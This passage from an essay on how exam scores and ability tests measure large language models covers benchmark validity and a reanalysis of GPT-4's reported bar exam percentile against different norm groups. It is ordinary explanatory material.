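# What Exam Scores and Ability Tests Show About Large Language Models

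## Exams, ability tests and what makes a score valid

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, write code or draft a letter. Developers, researchers and journalists judge these models largely by test scores. Some of the tests are exams written for people, such as the bar exam that American lawyers take before they may practise. Others are sets of problems meant to measure an ability, such as reasoning, that is used in many kinds of work. Both kinds produce a number that is easy to report and compare, but it is harder to decide how much one can conclude from it. Psychologists and educational testers have faced the same difficulty with people's scores for most of a century, and they discuss it as a question of validity.

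An item is a single question or problem. A standardized exam is a test written for people that examiners give and score under uniform rules. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Performance is the score a model gets on particular items under particular conditions. Capability is what the model can do, which researchers must infer from performance because they cannot observe it directly.

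### Two items and the inferences they need

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the benchmark now known as MMLU, includes a question about an encyclopedia salesman who ignores a sign warning salesmen and trespassers away from a recluse's grounds. He drives up to the house, and an explosive charge buried in the driveway goes off and injures him. The candidate must decide whether he can recover damages. Each option pairs a yes or a no with a reason, such as "No, because he ignored the sign," so the candidate has to get both the verdict and the reason right.

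An ability test can consist entirely of letter series to continue. The series a, d, g, j continues with m, because each letter is three places after the last. A harder series, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, continues with g, because it alternates between two series, one moving back through the alphabet by one letter and the other moving forward by two. Both examples come from the C-test and appear in *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014), a survey of how AI researchers test their systems. The test's designers generated the series by computer and calculated each one's difficulty from a mathematical measure of complexity (9 for the first series, 12 for the second), not from how many people fail it.

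The two items are interesting only because people want to draw a conclusion about the model from the answers, and that takes several steps.

| Step | Law question | Letter series |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to score | The model picks the right option on some share of the law questions | The model gives the right next letter in some share of the series |
| Score to further items of the same kind | It would do about as well on new questions from the same source | It would do about as well on new series from the same generator |
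| Score to capability | It can apply legal rules to a set of facts | It can find a rule from a few examples |
| Capability to success elsewhere | It would give a client sound advice | It would pick up an unfamiliar procedure from a few demonstrations |

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, work out which assumptions each kind of inference requires. Their general scheme is M(F) ∧ A → I, where measurements M of a set of models F, combined with assumptions A, yield an inference I. Bolder inferences require more assumptions.

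Three assumptions are enough to estimate a model's performance on new items from its test results using ordinary statistics. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out, for instance, items it was trained on; they must be drawn independently from one distribution; and there must be enough of them. The average error on the test, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), then estimates the expected error on new items. Here ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the key yᵢ.

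Inferring a capability from a score requires a different kind of evidence. The test items have to capture what is essential to the capability and represent its range, and the scoring rule has to reflect what success at it means. Even ten thousand more questions from the same source would not establish this. Claiming that the model will succeed elsewhere requires evidence that its performance holds up with other problems, data and measures. Deciding to deploy it requires still more, including a reason to think that the decision rule reflects the real costs and benefits. Freiesleben and Zezulka use a comparison from the educational measurement theorist Michael Kane, who likened such an argument to a bridge, which can collapse if one span fails even when the others are sound.

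Good answers on a test also fit more than one description of what the model did. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that success on legal items could count as general legal reasoning, as answering legal questions when the text supplies the facts, or as recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every item in the test, but they lead to different predictions about how well the model would write a memo citing current authority for a client.

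Reynolds also worries that good evidence for each step of an argument may not support the argument as a whole. Suppose one team shows that a model does well on legal exam questions, and a law firm shows that its own lawyers produce good memos with a product built on that model. Both findings may be sound, but the second does not rest on the first, because the firm tested the model together with a search tool and a lawyer checking its work.

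### How exam questions entered AI testing

Researchers began testing AI models with exam questions because older benchmarks were becoming too easy. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that models had beaten human scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, within about a year, and had matched them on its harder successor almost as quickly. Models had also been trained on Wikipedia and thousands of books, but hardly any benchmark tested the specialised knowledge in those texts. So students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

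The team gave the model a question, sometimes after a few solved examples, and counted as its answer the letter from A to D to which the model assigned the highest probability. The model wrote no argument, so only the letter was scored. For comparison with people, the team estimated expert-level accuracy at roughly 89.8%, using the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile where it could find one (about 87% on the medical licensing questions) and an educated guess where it could not.

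Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) thought MMLU's sources were too vague, so they built *AGIEval* from official exams, including the Chinese college entrance exam, which some 12 million people take each year, the American SAT, law school admission tests, and the Chinese lawyer qualification and civil service exams. Much of the material came from datasets that earlier researchers had compiled. The benchmark has 8,062 questions in 20 tasks. They kept only multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions, removing any that needed a human marker. This makes scoring uniform, but it also means that the models don't take the same exams as the human candidates. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, and people who had never heard of benchmarks began to hear about models' exam scores.

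### Tasks and abilities

Hernández-Orallo had already asked whether success at tasks is the right thing to measure. He started from two old definitions of artificial intelligence. Marvin Minsky called it the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, and John McCarthy called it the science and engineering of making intelligent machines.

Minsky's definition leads to task-oriented evaluation. The evaluator fixes a set of problems M and averages the results:

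Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, μ is a problem in M, p(μ) is the weight of that problem, and E[R(π, μ)] is the system's expected result on it. Only M and p determine what the score measures. That is fine for a system with one job, such as a chess program.

Ability-oriented evaluation fits McCarthy's definition. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. He calls tasks instruments and abilities constructs, which are things that a test is meant to measure but cannot observe directly. A household robot or an assistant has to handle jobs that its makers never listed, so its record on past tasks is a poor guide to how well it will do. In his OECD chapter, *Identifying artificial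 intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo notes that computers outplayed the best humans at chess in the late 1990s but needed some twenty more years, and a completely different method, to do the same at Go. *Just aware enough* (2026) adds that evidence about abilities is useful for oversight because it bears on how a system will behave when conditions change or something goes wrong.

Language models are general systems, so by this reasoning ability tests suit them better. But exams and puzzles can't simply be sorted into task tests and ability tests. College entrance exams, for example, test both abilities and learned skills, as Hernández-Orallo says. The question about the salesman can serve as a sample of legal exam questions or as evidence of reasoning from rules to facts, but the second use needs far more support.

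A benchmark named after an ability does not necessarily measure that ability. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of planning competitions, in which research teams enter programs that solve planning problems. The teams have already decided that the problems call for planning and have built programs to do it, so no program has to notice, in the middle of another task, that a plan would help. Letter-series tests may have the same problem. A programmer could write a short program that only continues letter series, and its high score would mostly reflect the programmer's ability.

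Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, attribute the problem to a missing definition. Social scientists explicitly define a loose background concept, such as reasoning, before they design an instrument to measure it, whereas machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the concept to the instrument. For the letter series, the missing definition might be "finding the simplest rule that fits a few examples and applying it to the next case". Once that definition is written down, anyone can see how much of reasoning it leaves out, such as deduction or the weighing of conflicting evidence.

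*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, similarly separates the phenomenon, the task and the metric for GSM8K, a well-known set of school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering the word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct number. Someone can accept the metric and still doubt that the task measures the phenomenon.

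### Construct validity and its parts

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct a test is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic statement of the idea in 1955. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites them for the point that validation is necessary whenever testers read a score as a measure of something they cannot define by a direct measuring operation. Reasoning, for example, cannot be measured directly the way a ruler measures length. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, attach validity to the interpretation of a score and not to the test. On this view, it makes little sense to call MMLU valid or invalid without saying what its scores are supposed to show, and even then validity is a matter of degree.

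One form of evidence is content validity, which is whether the items cover all the important aspects of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its questions use numbers that can be worked out by hand, so a benchmark made of them doesn't test arithmetic with large numbers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) explains that the content of a human test is hard to fix because the original items may be in the model's training data, while rewritten items may no longer measure the construct.

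Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates it with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. Discriminant validity means that a test correlates less closely with tests of different constructs. A mathematics benchmark full of long word problems would lack it if it ranked models exactly as a reading test does. Both kinds of validity are needed because, if every benchmark correlates with every other, agreement between two mathematics tests is weak evidence that they measure mathematical skill.

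Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with or predicts an outcome outside the test. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) applies this idea to medicine, where a model's score on medical questions should predict how well it does with actual patients. Checking this requires measuring the outcome, which costs much more than running another benchmark.

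The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that all of these are evidence for a single thing, construct validity. Freiesleben goes further in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). A nomological network is a theory of how a construct relates to other constructs and to things one can observe. Without one, he argues, the word "reasoning" in a claim about a model has no definite meaning for a benchmark to test. Reynolds replies that a firm can leave the construct out and study its own procedure on its own cases. The two positions are compatible. A firm can simply test the memos if it only wants to know whether a tool drafts acceptable ones, but predicting performance on untested work requires some account of what carries over from the tested work, which makes Freiesleben's demand hard to avoid.

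### The case against a benchmark of general ability

Some critics think that no benchmark can measure general language understanding. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that any dataset is finite and that particular people collected it in a particular setting, so adding more datasets would not solve the problem. They compare such a benchmark to a children's book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum of everything in the world and finds rooms with arbitrary labels and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

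Raji and colleagues base their argument on how researchers built such benchmarks. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and discarded some because of licences or awkward file formats. No theory of language understanding guided the choice, and all the text is in English. Benchmarking began in the 1980s with more modest tasks such as speech recognition, where researchers could check the test against the practical task. Raji and colleagues propose keeping benchmarks for well-defined tasks like these and studying broader capabilities in other ways, including systematic test suites, adversarial testing and close analysis of errors.

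This argument needs more than the fact that tests are finite. Every exam is finite, and a pollster can infer a country's views from a thousand answers because the pollster knows which population the sample came from. General ability has no such population, since nobody can list the tasks it covers, let alone draw from them at random, so test makers end up choosing tasks that are convenient. Stronger models do not solve this problem, because it comes from the limits of what a dataset can represent. The objection is much weaker against a test of one ability with a stated definition and limits. Raji and colleagues say they would expect the tasks in a legitimate test of general abilities to be chosen systematically or from a theory of those abilities, and this may be possible for a narrower test.

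### The best case for each kind of test

Using an existing exam saves much of the work of building a test. Experts have written the questions, an examining body has fixed the scoring rules, and thousands or millions of candidates have sat the paper. Zhong and colleagues emphasise that these exams set officially recognised standards for people and that a model's score can be compared with human results. In MMLU, part of the expert level used for comparison was a guess. An AI developer also doesn't write the official exam, so it can't shape the questions to suit its product. For some purposes, exam scores also require little further inference. A company that wants a model to tutor candidates for a licensing exam needs it to answer licensing questions correctly, and past papers test almost exactly that.

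The case for ability tests is strongest where no exam exists. Employers and regulators often want to know about work that nobody has tried with a model, including work that does not exist yet. Hernández-Orallo argues that skills grow out of abilities, and that as jobs change faster, general abilities will matter more than specialised skills, for machines as for people. If he is right, a sound measure of an ability would stay useful longer than any list of tasks. Designers can also generate new items by rule, as the C-test's designers did, and can set difficulty without reference to any group of test takers. Later researchers extended this approach to difficulty by rating how much of each ability an item demands. Letter series also require almost no specialist knowledge, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from a gap in the model's training text. But ability tests lack official standing,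 and their designers have to produce the convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence themselves. Until they have it, a score on letter series shows only how many series the model solved.

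## Exam results and how models were ranked against human candidates

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's score around the top 10% of test takers. The report also has a table of 34 exam and contest results, ranging from law school admission to wine theory for sommeliers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but its bar exam result is still worth examining because newspapers and legal scholars repeated it widely and another researcher later recalculated it from the underlying data.

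### The GPT-4 exam table

OpenAI took the questions from recent official past papers or commercial practice exams. For most multiple-choice papers, it adjusted its method on one exam and ran another once for the final score. It gave GPT-4 a few solved examples and had it write an explanation before choosing a letter, whereas the models in the first MMLU tests only chose a letter. One or two paid markers with relevant experience graded the formal essays. OpenAI also searched the training data for the exam questions and found none from the bar exam. Later experiments explored the limits of such searches.

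| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) | 213 (about 10th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 (about 63rd) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP Biology | 5 of 5 (85th–100th) | 4 of 5 (62nd–85th) |
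| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) |
| AMC 12 (the same for older pupils) | 60 of 150 (45th–66th) | 30 of 150 (4th–8th) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

These results are very uneven. GPT-4 got a nearly perfect score on the verbal part of the GRE but a middling mark on its essays, no better than GPT-3.5. Both models did poorly on AP English Literature, which American secondary pupils take for university credit. On the AMC 10, GPT-4 answered 5 of 25 questions correctly, about what guessing among five options would produce, yet it got 10 right on the AMC 12, which is supposed to be harder. Some of that difference may be luck, since a single run of 25 questions is a small sample.

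A percentile is the share of a reference group, called the norm group, that scored lower. Each exam in the table has a different norm group. GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile in the semifinal of the American biology olympiad, among candidates who had already qualified for that round. Its GRE percentiles rank it among people applying to graduate school. It would therefore make little sense to average these percentiles, or to conclude from them that the model is better at biology than at reading.

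Percentiles are also imprecise when an exam has only a few possible marks. About 15% of AP Biology candidates get the top mark of 5, so a 5 could mean anything from the 85th percentile upwards. OpenAI used the lower end of such ranges in its chart and described this as conservative. It cited the score distributions behind its percentiles for most exams, but not for the bar exam.

### The bar exam study

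Many American states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes twelve hours over two days. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, gave GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. They had circulated a draft when OpenAI released the model. Two of the four authors came from Casetext, a legal software company. Casetext had an interest in a good result because its new legal assistant ran on GPT-4, as LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reported.

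| Part | What candidates do | Time | Maximum points | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Exam | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 | 157 |
| Multistate Essay Exam | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 120 | 84 |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical tasks, such as writing a memo from supplied documents | 3 hours | 80 | 56 |
| Total | | 12 hours | 400 | 297 |

For the multiple-choice part, the team bought a practice exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the real test, had designed it to resemble a full paper. The team ran the exam three times for each set of prompts and settings and averaged the results. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the questions right, compared with 68% for the average student and 25% for guessing. It scored highest in contracts, at 88.1%, and below the average student in constitutional law and torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

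The essays and practical tasks came from the real July 2022 exam. Katz and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote fuller answers when given one sub-question at a time, so they split up the questions and lightly reworded the essay sub-questions as complete sentences. Two of the researchers, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, then agreed on a mark for each answer. They compared the answers with good ones by real candidates, which state examiners publish. Other lawyers who reviewed selected samples gave equal or higher marks.

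GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays, and most states regard 4 as a pass. Its best essay was on evidence (5.0) and its worst on civil procedure (3.5). Its errors included misdividing the assets of an invalid trust and misapplying the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that many lawyers consider one of the hardest in the law. GPT-4 also averaged 4.2 on the practical tasks, which the team had expected to go worse than the essays because the tasks are set in fictional jurisdictions and candidates have to put aside the law they know.

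States set the pass mark between 260 and 273, so a score of 297 would pass in all of them. OpenAI reports the score as 298, but the one-point difference does not affect any of the arguments below.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

The study was mainly about points and pass marks. The 2023 draft mentioned the percentile only in a footnote, which said that GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. Martínez (2024) tried to trace the figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, but the National Conference does not publish percentiles for the whole exam.

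Illinois, however, published percentile charts for its own, similar bar exam until it adopted the uniform exam in July 2019. In the February 2019 chart, a score of 290 is at the 85th percentile and 300 is at the 90th. A score of 298 is therefore at about the 89th percentile, which matches the published claim.

GPT-4 had been ranked against people who took the bar exam in February, most of whom had already failed it at least once. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again the following February. The *2022 Statistics Snapshot* (2023) in The Bar Examiner, the National Conference's magazine, counts 9,504 repeat candidates among the 17,080 people who sat the February 2022 exam, or 56%. In July, 8,676 of 45,871 were repeaters, or 19%. The imbalance was larger in Illinois, where The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2022* (2023) lists 429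 repeaters and 263 first-timers in February. Only 36% of those repeaters passed, compared with 56% of the first-timers.

On the Illinois chart for July 2018, a score of 290 is at the 59th percentile and 300 is at the 70th, so 298 falls at about the 68th. This drop of about twenty percentile points comes only from using a different sitting of the exam for comparison.

July candidates include repeaters too, so Martínez went on to estimate how GPT-4 would rank among first-timers alone. No chart exists for them. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which needs only a mean and a standard deviation. The National Conference gives first-timers a mean of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the essay half to have about the same mean, so he doubled this to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He worked out the standard deviation from New York's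 results with

σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the point on the standard bell curve below which the failing share of candidates lies. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, and they put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile.

This estimate combines a national mean with one state's pass rate, which could have made it inaccurate. But it is not very sensitive to the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 30 points would put GPT-4 at about the 64th percentile, and one of 40 points would put it at about the 60th.

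Martínez also compared GPT-4 with people who passed, since a claim about lawyers should use lawyers as the comparison group. He excluded everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. By his figures, 31% of first-time takers score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4, so the share of passers below GPT-4 is (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%. His results table also gives 45%, but the article's abstract gives 48%, which is the result of the same calculation for a score of 300. The difference is small, but both figures circulate. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, a 2025 paper on training models for bar questions, repeats the 45th-percentile figure.

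| Norm group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February 2019 | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| Illinois, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th (48th in the abstract) | 69th | 15th |

Martínez also ranks GPT-3.5 lower than OpenAI did, at about the 2nd percentile among first-time test takers instead of around the 10th overall. By his estimates, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by about 60 percentile points, not the 80 OpenAI had claimed, an improvement he still calls impressive.

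### One percentile worked by hand

The multiple-choice figure for first-timers is simple enough to check. Martínez uses a score of 158, a mean of 143.8 and a standard deviation that he computed from official July scores but did not print. It can be recovered from his table, which puts a score of 160 at the 82nd percentile. On a standard bell curve, 82% of people lie below 0.915 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation is (160 − 143.8) / 0.915, or about 17.7 points. GPT-4's distance from the mean is then

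z = (158 − 143.8) / 17.7 ≈ 0.80

and about 79% of a normal distribution lies below 0.80. GPT-4 is at the 79th percentile.

The recovered value is plausible, since The Bar Examiner's *Facts Figures Fall 2022* (2022) gives standard deviations of 17.8 for July 2021 and 17.0 for July 2022. Using 17.0 would raise the result by only one percentile point.

For all candidates together, the percentile can be calculated without assuming a bell curve, because The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)* gives the share of candidates in each five-point score band in 2022. In July, 80.2% scored 155.4 or less and another 8.0% fell in the next band, up to 160.4. A score of 158 is halfway through that band, so it is higher than roughly 84% of July scores. The same calculation for February gives 94%. The same score can therefore rank at the 94th percentile among February candidates, the 84th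 among July candidates or the 79th among first-timers.

Changing the instructions to the model has an effect of similar size. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. A bare request to answer the question lowered the score to 70.9%, while a prompt with several worked examples raised it to 79.5%. Those two scores convert to about 150 and 164 exam points, or the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time test takers. A model's percentile therefore depends on the prompt as well as the norm group, and a fair report would state both.

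### The essay marks

The discussion so far assumes that the score of 298 is correct. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice half of that score but had several objections to the essay half.

Official markers work from a detailed guide to each question, but Katz and colleagues do not report using one. They relied on published good answers from Maryland. The Maryland examiners describe these as neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones, and do not say what marks the answers received. A grader would probably struggle to tell a 4 from a 5 by comparing an answer with one whose mark is unknown.

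The two authors who did the marking also had no reported training in grading bar exams, and they knew which answers came from GPT-4. Official markers first grade 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them, and adjust their grading until they agree with one another. The outside lawyers marked blind, but Martínez points out that nothing suggests they had a marking guide or official training either.

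The conversion of essay marks into points is also a problem. The published totals are consistent with a simple proportion, since 4.2/6 × 120 is 84 and 4.2/6 × 80 is 56. In a real sitting, examiners scale essay marks so that the two halves of the exam have about the same mean and spread. A 4.2 could be worth more or less than 140 points out of 200, depending on how well the other candidates wrote. Nobody can work out the right conversion without those candidates' marks.

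GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so the essay marks would have to be badly wrong for it to have failed. Smaller errors could still change its ranking a lot, because many candidates have similar scores. Martínez calculates that nine fewer points on the essays would move GPT-4's ranking on that half of the exam from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time takers, and to below the 5th among those who passed.

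Martínez's estimate that GPT-4's essays rank at the 15th percentile among those who passed is probably somewhat too low. He removed everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, as if they had all failed. But the exam has no minimum for each part, so a candidate with weak essays can pass on strong multiple-choice answers. Martínez acknowledges this and expects the errors in the two halves to balance out. For the essays, however, every passer he removed had scored below GPT-4's 140, so counting them would raise its rank, though it would take a large number of them to bring GPT-4 up to the average lawyer.

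### The original authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito rejected the reanalysis when its first version appeared in 2023. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so* (2023), they stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. They also promised to clear up misunderstandings in the final version of their paper.

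Neither reason addresses the main objection, which is that February candidates are the wrong group. The July chart that Martínez used is from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic. The official averages show little sign of a decline. The Bar Examiner gives a July multiple-choice mean of 139.5 for 2018 and 140.3 for 2022. GPT-4 ranked lower on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions in every norm group in the table above, so leaving the essays out would not make an estimate more cautious.

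In the published version of the study, Katz and colleagues make a better-supported claim, that GPT-4 passes in every state that uses the exam. They concede that they could not reproduce the official marking, and they invite readers to look at the answers and judge for themselves. There is good evidence that GPT-4 passed, but not that it outperformed nine in ten aspiring lawyers.

### New papers and perfect scores

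Legal testing has since expanded beyond a single licensing exam. *LEXam* (2025), for example, is a benchmark built from 340 law exams. Using many exams makes a result less dependent on the topics covered in any one of them, but it does not by itself provide a single group of human candidates to rank a model against, because different people sat each exam.

AFP reported in July 2026 that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, where the best secondary-school pupils from each country write full proofs. NDTV reported the same month that 7 of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. Three years earlier, GPT-4 had done no better than guessing on a multiple-choice contest for ordinary schools.

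The olympiad avoids two of the weaknesses of the bar exam study. Its problems are new every year, so a system trained before the contest cannot have seen them, and everyone in the norm group attempted the same problems. Official marking is also possible. In 2025, the olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs of a Google DeepMind model. The bar exam study used questions from past exams, and the researchers marked the essays themselves.

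A perfect score on the 2026 olympiad paper is higher than the scores of 659 of the 666 contestants, which puts it at about the 99th percentile of an exceptionally strong group. It is also the highest possible rank. A system that solved the problems easily would get the same score and percentile as one that barely solved them, so the contest can no longer be used to distinguish such systems, whichever norm group is chosen.

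### What a percentile leaves open

A correctly computed percentile shows the share of people in a stated group who did worse on a particular exam, marked in a particular way. On the bar exam, GPT-4 did better than about three in five first-time candidates, according to the best estimate, though there is real doubt about the essay half. Such a result is useful for judging whether a model can produce passing answers to such papers.

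Human candidates' bar exam scores may understate how much law they know, because the exam is pass or fail and they gain little from scoring well above the pass mark. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), Martínez compares them to a recruit who must run a mile in seven minutes and so has no reason to train for six. On admission tests such as the LSAT, by contrast, a higher score can get a candidate into a better school. It may therefore be easier for a model to reach a given percentile on the bar exam than on a test where everyone is trying to do as well as possible.

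The exam also differs from legal practice. It covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and its multiple-choice questions are unlike lawyers' daily work. Martínez regards the essays as closer to real work, so he gives weight to GPT-4's lower rank on them. Exams and practice also differ in medicine, where researchers have run trials to test whether models with good exam results help people who ask them for advice.

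Examiners can assume that human candidates have many abilities the exam does not test. A typical candidate has spent at least seven years in higher education, including law school, and has had to write, research and argue during that time. A model can get the same score without that experience, so people and models with equal scores may still differ widely in their other abilities.

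## Whether an exam question tests the same thing in a model as in a person

People who have the skills the bar exam tests usually also have abilities it leaves out, such as noticing that a client has omitted something or recognising a problem that needs a specialist. A law firm can therefore assume that someone who has passed the exam has these abilities too. There is much less reason to assume this of a language model that passes.

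In 2023, after OpenAI had publicised GPT-4's bar exam percentile, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that a model has seen so many similar questions in its training text that it can get by with "a much shallower level of reasoning" than human candidates, who have to develop reasoning skills that they then use at work. They add that professional exams test a lot of subject knowledge and few practical skills, which are hard to test in a standardised way. The exams therefore "overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good at."

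Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, gives the example of an employer who may test a lorry driver's driving but takes for granted that the driver can understand an order from the boss. He explains that psychologists identify human abilities partly by looking for test results that rise and fall together across people. Two quite different processes can therefore end up under one heading "simply because they are correlated in the human species", and a machine might have one without the other. Researchers have built programs that excel at IQ-test problems and can do nothing else. Because those programs were specialised, they show that a machine can have one skill without the others, but not that this happens in a general language model.

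*Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) describes an early case of a language model that had one skill without another that normally accompanies it in people. The psychologist Taylor Webb found that GPT-3, which developers have long since replaced, beat a group of undergraduates on some tests of analogy. He also gave it a story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles and asked how to move gumballs from one bowl to another with items such as a cardboard tube. GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate nonsense, though Webb says children solve this problem easily.

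### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

Specialists in psychological testing call the missing condition measurement invariance, which means that equal scores mean the same thing in two groups. Let X stand for the answers to a test, ξ for the construct it is meant to measure, and g for the group, here people or models. Invariance requires

P(X | ξ, g) = P(X | ξ)

In other words, once we know how much of the construct a test taker has, learning whether it is a person or a model should not change our prediction of the answers. A common version treats the answer to item i as

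Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where τᵢ is a baseline that reflects how easy the item is, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the construct, and εᵢ is noise. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to stop giving human tests to AI systems, distinguishes strong invariance from a weaker form in which only the λᵢ have to match. Under the weaker form, an item can reflect the construct in both groups and still give models a fixed head start, which makes it unsafe to compare average scores.

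Validation on people has already failed to carry over to language models for personality questionnaires. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of giving 45 questionnaires to 50 models. A single response tendency, which cut across the traits the questionnaires were written to measure, explained 47.1% of the variation in scores.

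A question shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. For example, a mathematics problem in dense prose may be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are just as good at mathematics. A gap in average scores is not enough to show this, since one group may be better at the subject.

Here is an invented example. A law test has five questions, and the table includes only people and models that got exactly three right.

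| Question | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State a rule of evidence | 50% | 95% |
| 2. Define a legal term | 60% | 95% |
| 3. Apply a rule to a short story | 60% | 60% |
| 4. Work out an heir from a drawn family tree | 80% | 20% |
| 5. Spot a fact missing from the question | 50% | 30% |

Each column adds up to 300%, or three questions per test taker. Only question 3 works the same way in both groups. If the examiner replaced the family tree with a second question like question 1, the people's average would fall to 2.7 and the models' would rise to 3.75, although neither group's abilities would have changed. If real exams resemble this one, a model's rank among human candidates depends partly on the examiner's mix of questions.

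### Errors on questions that people find easy

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models on sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They used a survey of people's expectations to estimate the percentage of ordinary people who would fail each question. The estimate was 18% for unscrambling "efe" and 97% for the anagram of "acknowledgements".

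The models generally did worse as questions got harder for people, but they made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. It showed no clear gain on easy ones, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions. It was therefore risky to assume that a model that could add two 50-digit numbers would also get 3913 + 92 right, as we could with a person.

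All 32 models date from 2020 to 2023, and none reasoned at length before answering, as later models do. Zhou and colleagues then collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of 2024, but examples can't show how common such failures were. The study also used everyday tasks and judged difficulty by how hard people expected them to be, whereas exam boards have records of how real candidates did on each question.

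### Exam questions that are hard for people

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use such records. The usual method is to rank questions by how many people fail them, rank them again by how models do, and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared more than 20 models, up to GPT-5, with student results on English reading, SAT and medical licensing questions. More than 300 medical students had tried each of the 667 medical questions. Li and colleagues treated the models as a class of examinees and estimated each question's difficulty for them with the Rasch model, a standard formula in testing:

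P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

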